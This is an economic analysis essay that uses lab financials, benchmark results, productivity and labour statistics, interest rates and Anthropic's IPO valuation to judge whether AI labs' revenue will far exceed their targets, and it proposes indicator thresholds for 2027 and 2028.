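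Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the staff standard on any task in November either. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two of Anthropic's models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Epoch AI had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first attempt and the staff now partly automate it.

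The gap between two models with the same index score is good evidence that benchmark scores have risen faster than usefulness. Mowshowitz (2026) reached a similar view in *AI #197* from using GPT-6.2 Astra, which seemed to have become more intelligent but less useful in several ways.

Labs can sell a lot of AI without fully automating jobs, though. *Introducing Real-SWE* (Specific Labs, 2026) tests agents on private code from real companies, and the best agent, Fable 5.1, succeeded in 38.8 percent of its attempts. The test has only ten tasks, so the exact figure means little. Still, the labs have earned more from coding than from anything else, even while agents failed many ordinary engineering tasks. An accountant could also find AI worth paying for long before it could do the job alone. If AI fails Epoch AI's standard, that is therefore weak evidence that the labs will miss their targets,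 and stronger evidence that AI won't soon take over whole jobs.

### Is progress speeding up?

The Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising by about 15 points a year when Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169, so one release added about four months of progress at that rate. Stewart reports that the score was above the earlier trend for reasoning models but calls it "just one data point".

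This data point is uncertain because Epoch AI revises the scores. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, three points below its later score. That revision is more than half the size of Fable 5.2's lead. A better test would be whether the record stays above the trend over the next two or three releases, since errors in one model's score would matter less by then.

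The single score also doesn't show what kind of progress a lab is making. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Software companies would presumably pay more for those three extra points in software engineering than for a record in mathematics. If the overall index accelerated mainly because models got better at proofs, the gains might add little revenue.

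Using ordinary office software is a more commercially important skill, and the Remote Labor Index evaluators consider it one of the agents' weakest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at roughly 40 minutes a task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent and needed about 75 minutes. Speed improved more than accuracy. The faster pace would help a lab serve more customers with the same chips, but the new model still leaves more than a quarter of the tasks undone.

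### Growth at a large scale

A lab's growth rate would only slowly show whether its revenue is on course to far exceed its target or just meet it. To reach three times their targets in 2030, the two labs' combined revenue has to double every year, or grow about 19 percent a quarter. To meet its own target, each lab needs to grow roughly 70 percent a year, or 14 percent a quarter. A single good product launch could easily account for the difference between those quarterly rates.

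Anthropic's growth slowed sharply in the third quarter of 2026, but at 47 percent it was still well above the rate on either path, so the slowdown doesn't yet count against the high-revenue scenario. It casts more doubt on whether Anthropic will reach its own threshold of $600 billion in 2028, which requires growth of more than 30 percent every quarter.

Mowshowitz mentions two possible reasons for the slowdown: customers disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and they were concerned about how Fable retains data. If those were the main causes, demand for AI in general could still have been strong. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50 percent in the same quarter, so Anthropic seems to have stopped gaining on OpenAI without losing much ground to it.

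Most of Anthropic's growth has come from existing customers. Sacra puts the company's net revenue retention at about 900 percent, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. Total revenue grew about twelvefold in that year, so those customers probably account for around three-quarters of current sales. This is encouraging, because firms that have tried the product keep buying more. It also means that next year's revenue will depend largely on how fast a few thousand companies decide to expand their use.

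Few of those customers have committed to keep buying. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue that it had yet to earn, less than its sales in the third quarter. In an on-target or high-revenue future, more firms would presumably sign long contracts as AI became essential to their operations. In a failed boom, usage fees could fall within weeks, while the lab would remain bound by its computing contracts for years.

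Some of the revenue is also of poor quality. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its rules contributed 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026) reports that some outside experts believe much of this came from distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Those customers may later compete with Anthropic at lower prices.

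### Whose budget pays for AI?

Businesses outside China spend almost $1.5 trillion a year on software, according to technology analyst Ben Bajarin, quoted by Fried. The labs' combined targets are a little over a third of that, so three times the targets would exceed the full amount. The labs could meet their targets by taking a large part of software budgets, but the high-revenue scenario almost has to draw on money that firms now spend on wages.

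Large companies still spend only a small share of their budgets on Anthropic. Half of the Fortune 500, a list of the biggest US firms by revenue, pay it at least $100,000 a year, but those firms spent less than 0.1 percent of their total expenses on Anthropic in the third quarter. Suppose remote work makes up 10 percent of a company's expenses, and AI does half of that work for 20 percent of the old wages. The company would then spend 1 percent of its total expenses on AI, more than ten times the share these customers spent on Anthropic.

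Customers cutting other costs to pay for AI would be the informative sign. Firms might stop replacing staff who leave, or end outsourcing contracts, and tell investors that they spent part of the savings on AI. Small spending on AI leaves plenty of room for growth, as Bajarin argues, but it doesn't help distinguish between the futures in the table because they all start from it.

How the labs charge is a weaker clue. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic earned $26.3 billion, or 79 percent of its revenue, from usage fees and the rest from subscriptions. Subscription revenue depends on how many people use the product, but usage fees depend on how much work the AI does, so they can grow while a customer's staff shrinks. However, a programmer who asks an agent for more help also generates usage fees, so a high share doesn't prove that AI is replacing anyone.

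Surveys of workers, such as Epoch AI's own polling, could reveal a change in how people use AI before it shows up in company accounts. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* notes that people who use AI at work mostly use it for only part of a task. If they began handing over whole tasks, Epoch AI would expect more job disruption and continued fast revenue growth for the labs.

### The price of the best models

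Anthropic charges 20 percent less for its newest model, Fable 5.2, than for the previous one, Fable 5.1. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) lists Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Fable 5.1 costs $10 and $50. A price cut on a better model is more consistent with a scenario in which AI becomes cheap than with one in which labs earn high revenue.

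However, the price of a token can fall while the price of a task rises. Fable 5.2 wrote almost four times as many tokens as a typical competitor on a set of nine tests, and each task cost an average of $26.54. A professional paid $50 an hour earns that in about 32 minutes, so the model would cost slightly more than the professional for a half-hour task but less than 8 percent as much for a seven-hour task.

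Customers will pay these bills only for some kinds of work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) points out that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks. If that remained true of each new top model, the labs would sell their best work to a small group of customers and compete on price for everything else. The sign to watch is therefore what customers pay for a finished task compared with a person's wage for doing it. Working out that payment requires the number of tokens the task took as well as the price per token.

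### Margins

Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 15 percent in the third quarter of 2026, down from 19 percent in the second. This measure is operating profit as a share of revenue, before the costs of stock pay and charitable contributions. With all costs included, Sacra puts the third-quarter margin at −3 percent, partly because Anthropic spent about $2 billion matching donations that quarter. Cash flow looks healthier, with operations bringing in $6.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026 after using $2 billion in the same months of 2025.

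The net loss of $23.3 billion is useless as a sign because almost $22 billion of it came from changes in the accounting value of convertible notes and similar instruments, which had nothing to do with selling AI.

Anthropic attributes the narrower margin mainly to $5 billion of short-term computing power. If half of that was a premium for short notice, which is a guess, the adjusted margin would have been about 30 percent without it. Price cuts also contributed, reducing revenue by $600 million. Without them, the margin would have been nearly three points higher if customers had bought the same amount.

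Anthropic's margin fell both because computing was scarce and because competition was strong. Scarcity is compatible with high revenue, since it means customers wanted more than Anthropic could supply cheaply. Strong competition is a sign that AI will be cheap. The two causes should become easier to tell apart over the next year, as Anthropic's long-term computing contracts replace expensive short-term ones. If the margin is still low then, falling prices will be the more likely explanation, unless Anthropic has moved a lot more computing to research.

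### Sales beyond coding

More than 11,900 customers paid Anthropic at least $100,000 each in the year to September 2026. They paid an average of about $2.2 million each, for a total of $26.1 billion, or 74 percent of revenue. The other 40 million customers paid an average of about $230, close to the price of a year's subscription at $20 a month.

If Anthropic reached $600 billion in revenue and large customers still supplied 74 percent of it, 11,900 of them would have to pay an average of $37 million each. With 100,000 large customers, the average would be $4.4 million. The larger customer base seems more plausible, but few companies outside the software industry write enough code to spend millions of dollars a year on programming tools, so most of the new customers would need to use AI for other work.

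Anthropic has become less dependent on its biggest buyers. Its five largest customers supplied about 25 percent of revenue in the first nine months of the year and 21 percent in the third quarter, which implies roughly 29 percent in the first half. But its customers could become more varied without Claude doing more kinds of work, because a bank can use it mainly for programming. The split between usage fees and subscriptions doesn't separate coding from other work either.

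There are products for lawyers, financial analysts and scientists. Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, but that does not mean they use it heavily. Sacra notes that Anthropic has not yet shown a commercially significant, separate source of revenue from scientific research.

Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from sectors where better models easily pay for themselves, such as finance, law and chip design. If they are right, a lab could earn enormous sums while most offices still used AI only for emails and summaries. They built a test around those sectors, and the best model scored only 12 percent when the test came out in November. A rapid rise in that score would be a good early sign of AI doing high-priced work beyond ordinary programming.

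The argument depends on those sectors being large enough. Finance and law employ many highly paid people, but they check work carefully and face strict regulation. A handful of industries seem unlikely to pay the labs three times their revenue targets by 2030 unless AI also makes those industries much bigger.

### Thresholds for 2027 and 2028

Anthropic listed its shares in November, raising a record $81.3 billion according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It must now publish quarterly results, which will make its accounts much easier to follow than OpenAI's. The thresholds below are the author's judgement, and results between them would be only weak evidence for or against these scenarios.

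| Sign | For high revenue by the end of 2027 | Against by the end of 2027 | For high revenue by the end of 2028 | Against by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | At least $400 billion | Below $200 billion | At least $800 billion | Below $400 billion |
| Best score on the Remote Labor Index | At least 60% | Below 30% | At least 85% | Below 50% |
| Epoch AI's staff tasks that AI passes | At least half | One or none | Nearly all | Fewer than half |
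| Large customers' spending on Anthropic, as a share of their expenses | At least 0.3% | Below 0.15% | At least 0.7% | Below 0.3% |
| Price per million tokens written by the best widely sold model | At least $40 | Below $15 | At least $40 | Below $10 |
| Anthropic's adjusted operating margin | At least 25% | Below 10% | At least 30% | Below 10% |
| Share of lab revenue from work other than coding | At least a third | Below a fifth | At least half | Below a third |

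The revenue thresholds assume that both labs keep counting sales as they do now. To reach $400 billion by the end of 2027, the labs' combined revenue would have to keep growing 2.6-fold a year, its pace in October 2026. If it grew 70 percent a year instead, it would be about $240 billion by then, so the table marks results near that figure as inconclusive. If it were still below $400 billion at the end of 2028, growth would have to return to 2.6-fold a year for the labs to earn three times their targets in 2030.

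The best score on the Remote Labor Index is 15.8 percent, but recent progress has been faster than the threshold requires. The odds of success rose about sevenfold in roughly the first eight months. Two more increases of that size at the same pace would bring the score to 58 percent in early 2027 and 91 percent by that autumn. Two scores are a poor basis for a trend, especially since the evaluators improved the setup between them. Even so, a score below 30 percent at the end of 2027 would mean that progress had slowed a great deal.

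If Anthropic's revenue rose from $81 billion to $600 billion and large customers still accounted for the same share of it, they would have to spend about 0.7 percent of their expenses on Anthropic. The last row requires figures that the labs don't now publish separately, so it may still have to be estimated from surveys and customers' accounts.

A high score on the Remote Labor Index, combined with token prices below $15 and thin margins, would be evidence for the cheap AI scenario, even if revenue were still growing quickly. In a failed boom, test results would be weak, margins would be negative, and the labs would keep paying for computing that few customers wanted. But one excellent model could raise test scores, prices and sales together for a few quarters, so passing several thresholds at once would be weaker evidence than passing the same number of independent ones.

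## Which signs would appear in the wider economy and financial markets?

If AI earned trillions of dollars by doing work that employers now pay people to do, national statistics on output, jobs and wages would eventually change. Bond and share prices could move earlier, because they depend on what investors expect. These signs are harder to interpret than a lab's accounts, since recessions, tariffs and government borrowing affect them too. They also make it hard to tell whether labs are earning high revenue or selling AI cheaply, because AI sold at cost would raise productivity at least as much as AI that made its developers rich.

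### Nordhaus's tests

The best-known list of economic signs comes from *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity* (2021) by William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate. He looks for a point after which growth rises rapidly because improvements in computing and AI build on one another.

The model behind the tests has two inputs: labour, which grows slowly, and information capital, such as computers and software, which improves quickly. As in Barnett's growth model, the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between them. If it is above 1, firms keep shifting towards information capital, whose share of income approaches 100 percent. Growth is then roughly:

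Growth of output = h + s × (Y/K)

Here h is how fast information capital improves each year, s is the share of output that people invest, and Y/K is output per unit of capital. Y/K grows at rate h, so growth keeps accelerating. If h is 10 percent, s is 20 percent and Y/K starts at 0.3, output grows 16 percent a year at first and 26 percent a year a decade later.

The table compares Nordhaus's findings with recent US data. The findings on capital prices and wages come from *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion that summarises the paper. The others come from an earlier draft, Nordhaus (2017), which reached the same conclusion as the published version.

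| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's finding | Recent US data |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | About 1, too uncertain to tell | No reliable regular estimate |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No, about 1% a year from 2000 to 2014 | No clear break |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, by about half a point a year since 2000 | Record high of 47.3% |
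| Capital grows ever faster than output | No, it grew slightly more slowly | No regular test |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Yes, but slowly | Software and research still gaining |
| Official figures miss more and more productivity growth | No sign of this | No regular estimate |
| Capital goods become much cheaper | Only slowly, apart from computers | AI chip rents up about 30% in 2026 |
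| Wages grow ever faster | No, wage growth was slowing | Real hourly pay up 0.7% in a year |

Wages are on the list because, in the model, the economy grows so fast that workers' pay soars even though their share of it shrinks. The price of capital goods is hard to interpret during a boom, because cheap capital lets firms replace labour, but strong demand for AI has made chips more expensive to rent.

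In Nordhaus's 2017 simulations, economic growth passes 20 percent a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80 percent. Extending the trend in capital's share, he estimated that it would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years, and concluded that the singularity was not near. The share is now 47.3 percent and, at the same pace, would reach 80 percent in another 70 years.

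That date deserves little weight because the model describes an accelerating process, so extending a straight line from its early years will put the singularity too late. A commenter in the forum discussion also objected that the tests use a fairly small amount of short-term data. The tests are better for checking whether a transformation has begun than for predicting when one will begin.

### A monthly update

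The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now updates a version of these tests every month. Its *Tracking the economic singularity* keeps three of Nordhaus's signs and adds others, including energy use and interest rates. It drops the ratio of capital to output because AI might first raise it by requiring a lot of new capital, then lower it by making each unit of capital far more productive.

The researchers compare each of 12 indicators with simulations based on its behaviour up to 2019. A value above the 80th percentile counts as mild evidence of a transformation, and one at or above the 95th as strong evidence. On July 1, 2026, two indicators gave strong evidence, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. The researchers saw no decisive evidence of a transformation.

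An indicator can get a high rating simply by continuing an old rise, because the simulations hold each indicator's trend flat from 2010. Both indicators with strong ratings, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, continue such a rise. The six positive ratings are therefore weaker evidence than they may seem, even though chance alone would produce only two or three.

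One of the neutral indicators, more specific to automation, estimates how much of each dollar spent on electronics goes to owners of capital rather than workers, through the entire supply chain. That share would approach 100 percent if machines could build more machines without people, but it is flat or falling slightly.

### Productivity

US output per hour rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on December 8. Output grew while hours worked stayed the same, as one would expect if AI were doing more of the work.

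Over the whole year, though, productivity rose only 2.4 percent. It has grown 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle and close to the average of 2.2 percent since 1947.

The quarterly number is also unreliable. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported the bureau's first estimate on November 5, and a revision five weeks later added 1.3 points. If ordinary quarterly swings have a standard deviation of 3 points, the average over n quarters has a standard error of 3/√n. A lasting rise of 1 point would take 36 quarters, or nine years, to reach twice that error. A rise of 3 points, about what the Anthropic Institute's substantial scenario implies by 2030, would take one year.

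Optimists think productivity has already started to improve. In *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, Ma (2026) reports economist Erik Brynjolfsson's view that the United States is entering the "harvest phase" of a J-curve. Firms adopting a new technology first spend time and money on training and reorganisation, which holds down measured productivity until the benefits arrive. This is plausible, but it makes the data harder to use as a test, because weak productivity could mean either that AI isn't helping or that firms are still preparing to use it.

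Productivity can also rise without any new technology. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* explains that firms often keep more staff than they need during a downturn and cut the spare hours later. Labour input grew about 1.3 points a year more slowly through 2025 than between 2013 and 2019, while output growth barely changed. But growth in capital input also slowed, and firms replacing workers with machines would presumably need more capital.

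Changes in the mix of workers can also raise average productivity. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* notes that tighter immigration policy has removed many workers from low-productivity sectors such as farming. Suppose 90 workers each produce $100,000 a year and ten each produce $50,000. If five of the ten leave, average output per worker rises 2.5 percent even though nobody has become more productive.

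Data centre construction also makes growth harder to interpret, because it adds to output whether or not anyone later wants the computing power. Growth could therefore look healthy in a failed boom until construction stopped. The Economist cites an estimate by Jason Furman of Harvard that data centres and related investment produced roughly 90 percent of US growth in the first half of 2025. It also cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that found almost no productivity gain after excluding the effect of such investment.

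### Jobs in exposed occupations

Payroll data give more detail than national totals. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. It sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks AI could affect, then tracks employment in each group by age.

They find no widespread loss of jobs. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell about 11 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the other three groups, it grew about 10 percent. Employment of these young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15 percent a year earlier. Firms seem to be hiring fewer young people rather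 than dismissing more of them, and there is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

The gap is larger where people use AI to automate tasks than where they use it as an assistant. It also remains after Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology companies and control for exposure to higher interest rates. These results are evidence that AI contributes to the gap. But the gap shrinks when they control for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used, and national surveys show smaller gaps. The researchers describe the pattern as a correlation and don't claim that AI caused it.

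The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* repeats the main measurements every month for a fixed set of firms. When the dashboard launched, the set had 25,000 firms, which employed 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations in November 2022. Following the same firms prevents changes in ADP's customer list from distorting the trend, but it leaves out start-ups and firms that close. An AI company that replaced an older competitor would therefore hardly affect the figures.

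Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard* that employment in occupations highly exposed to AI grew 0.1 percent in the year to July, compared with 1.1 percent in the least exposed occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed jobs, employment was 3 percent lower than a year earlier, the 34th monthly decline in a row.

These losses are tiny compared with what trillions in revenue would probably require. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4 percent of the jobs in the sample. If about 60 percent of them were in exposed occupations, a 19 percent shortfall would come to less than 1 percent of all jobs. The sign is useful mainly because it might appear early, but the decline began in October 2023 and, with the fullest set of controls, only became statistically significant in 2024.

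### Labour's share of output

Labour's share of US nonfarm business output was 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. *U.S. businesses produced more per hour* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported that the second quarter's 52.9 percent was already a record low. In the Anthropic Institute's substantial scenario, the share for the whole economy falls by nearly 4 points by the start of 2030, or about 0.3 points a quarter. The latest fall of 0.2 points isn't far from that pace.

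But tariffs can also lower the measured labour share. Haver Analytics, an economic data company, points out that the official measure counts customs duties as part of output, although the money goes to the government. If higher duties added 1 percent to measured output, a labour share of 53.2 percent would drop to 52.7 percent even if firms divided their income between workers and owners as before. After removing such taxes, Haver found no AI-driven decline in data up to the first quarter of 2026.

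An ordinary recovery also lowers labor's share of income, because profits usually rise before wages do. Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose 18.7 percent over the past year. A fall in labor's share that continued through a recession, when profits normally shrink faster than pay, would be better evidence of automation.

The delays in the table are for US data. The time needed to recognise a lasting change is a rough judgement.

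| Sign | Delay before publication | Time to recognise a lasting change | Ordinary event that looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young workers' jobs in exposed occupations | About six weeks | A year or more | Firms hire fewer juniors in a slowdown |
| Productivity | Five weeks, with a revision after ten | One to nine years, depending on size | Firms cut spare hours after a downturn |
| Labour share | Five weeks, with a revision after ten | Several years | Profits recover before wages |
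| Real interest rates | Same day | Months, if the cause is clear | Government borrows more |
| Share prices | Same day | Months, if the cause is clear | Investors become more optimistic |

Anton Korinek, one of the economists behind the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, told Axios that the next year or two will show how quickly AI is spreading through the economy. That timeline seems optimistic for the slower scenarios. Axios adds that other economic shocks could hide the early signs, and the scenarios diverge sharply only closer to 2030.

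### Should interest rates rise in advance?

The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that investors' expectations of explosive growth should show up in real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, years before the growth begins. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. With fewer people willing to lend, the rate has to rise. A standard formula for this is:

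Real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth of consumption

Impatience is how much people prefer to consume now rather than a year from now. θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If θ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much.

With impatience of 1 percent a year and growth of 2 percent, the real interest rate is 3 percent. If everyone knew that growth would jump to 30 percent after five years, average growth over ten years would be 16 percent, so the rate on a ten-year loan would be 17 percent today. If people gave the jump only a 10 percent chance, the rate would be about 3.8 percent, and if they gave it a 50 percent chance, it would be 7.7 percent.

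Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds and surveys of expected inflation from many countries to show that long-term real interest rates are higher when people expect faster growth. This supports the mechanism, but the countries in the data expected growth of a few percent a year, and nobody has observed how savers behave when they expect 30 percent. In early 2023, Chow and colleagues concluded from low real rates that markets weren't expecting transformative AI within 30 years.

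Rates have risen since then. The real yield on ten-year US government bonds reached 2.92 percent on November 16, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). In its July update, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab judged real rates to be mild evidence of a transformation. In the example above, though, a real yield of 2.92 percent would correspond to expected growth of only 1.9 percent a year.

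Borrowing for data centres is one of several other explanations for higher rates. Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026) describes a study by AMRO, which monitors East Asian economies. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued about $160 billion of dollar debt in the first nine months of 2026, a fifth as much as the US Treasury raised in long-term bonds. For January 2023 to October 2026, AMRO compared the days when these companies announced new bonds with other days. Ten-year government yields rose 0.038 percentage points more on announcement days, and real yields 0.031 points more.

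The sample has only 14 announcements. If all 14 increases had lasted, they would add up to about half a percentage point. The full effect could be bigger because, according to the study, investors often anticipate large deals. The borrowing is partly tied to expectations about AI, since the companies hope to sell computing power, but it reflects the plans of five companies rather than a general belief that everyone will soon be rich.

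Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames high long-term yields on government deficits rather than AI investment. Yields hardly moved when AI shares fell sharply in early November, and Brooks argues that they should have fallen if AI investment had been holding them up. MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026) reports that yields fell sharply during a sell-off in October, then rose again because investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates. Neither episode settles whether AI investment was keeping yields high, since frightened investors tend to buy government bonds whatever the cause of their fear.

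Real yields can also rise because investors are more worried about growth, which is the opposite of the cause Chow and colleagues have in mind. The expected inflation rate implied by ten-year US bonds fell from 2.36 percent to 2.15 percent in November, according to the Chinese financial site JRJ (2026), which attributes the change partly to fears of an economic slowdown. The real yield is the ordinary yield minus expected inflation, so if the ordinary yield had stayed the same, the real yield would have risen by 0.21 percentage points.

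Their argument has other difficulties. Office workers who expected AI to take their jobs might save more, which would lower rates even if the economy was about to grow quickly. People who expected AI to cause human extinction would save less, so a rise in rates could reflect fear of catastrophe as easily as hope of growth. In one passage of Nordhaus's 2017 draft, real rates fall to zero as growth accelerates. But this seems inconsistent with the draft's own model, in which each unit of capital becomes more productive without limit and borrowers could afford to pay ever higher rates.

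A more practical problem with using real interest rates to predict lab revenue is that labs could sell trillions of dollars' worth of services without explosive growth. In the substantial scenario, expected growth over the next decade might be only 2 percentage points higher than usual. With a θ of 1, real rates would also rise by 2 points, but large deficits could cause the same rise. Moderate real rates are therefore fairly good evidence that investors don't expect explosive growth soon, but weak evidence about whether the labs will triple their revenue targets.

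### What Anthropic's share price implies

A lab's share price is more directly related to its revenue. Anthropic sold shares at $83 each in November, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The shares closed their first day of trading, November 19, at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). At that price the company was worth about $1.75 trillion.

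A simple calculation can turn this value into a probability. Suppose Anthropic either reaches revenue of $1 trillion in four years or is worth $1 trillion today without that prospect. If it reaches $1 trillion of revenue, it keeps 30 percent as profit, and investors value it at 20 times profit, or $6 trillion. Investors want a return of 12 percent a year, so the value today is:

$6 trillion / 1.12⁴ = $3.81 trillion

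The implied probability is how far the actual market value lies between the two possible values:

Probability = ($1.75 trillion − $1 trillion) / ($3.81 trillion − $1 trillion) = 27 percent

At the offer price, the answer is 18 percent. The table starts from the closing price and changes one assumption at a time, except in the last two rows.

| Assumption | Implied probability of $1 trillion in revenue |
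|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 27% |
| Profit margin of 20% | 49% |
| Profit margin of 40% | 18% |
| Value of 15 times profit | 40% |
| Value of 30 times profit | 16% |
| Required return of 8% | 22% |
| Required return of 20% | 40% |
| Six years instead of four | 37% |
| Worth $0.5 trillion otherwise | 38% |
| Worth $1.5 trillion otherwise | 11% |
| Margin of 20% and value of 15 times profit | 83% |
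| Margin of 40% and value of 30 times profit | 11% |

The less profit we assume huge revenue would bring, the more likely investors must think that revenue is for a given price to make sense. If a trillion dollars of revenue would earn little profit, investors must be nearly certain of that revenue to justify the price. The same price could therefore mean that investors expect huge revenue with thin margins, or that they think huge revenue is unlikely but would be extremely profitable.

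The price is also consistent with Anthropic only meeting its target of $200 billion in revenue in 2028. With the same profit margin and a valuation of 20 times profit, the company would be worth $0.96 trillion today after two years of discounting, close to the $1 trillion in the calculation. But investors often pay far more than 20 times profit for fast-growing companies. At 37 times profit, meeting the target would justify the entire $1.75 trillion price, and the implied probability of $1 trillion in revenue would be zero.

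Slower growth could also justify the price. A $1.75 trillion valuation requires about $1.05 trillion of revenue in ten years by Damodaran's method, which works backwards from a valuation to the revenue needed to justify it. Anthropic could reach that revenue in the mid-2030s even if its 2028 revenue fell well short of three times its target for that year.

Anthropic sold about 980 million shares, just over 5 percent of the company. When so few shares are available, a small group of enthusiastic buyers can set a high price. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that week that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. Anthropic's shares rose on a day when worries about AI helped push major US share indexes to seven-month lows, so its price was a poor guide to how investors felt about the industry.

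OpenAI plans to list in 2027, which will make the labs' share prices somewhat more informative. If Anthropic's shares rose while OpenAI's fell, investors would probably expect customers to switch to Anthropic. If both companies' values rose much faster than their reported sales, investors would more likely expect a larger market, though they might instead expect wider profit margins on the same revenue.
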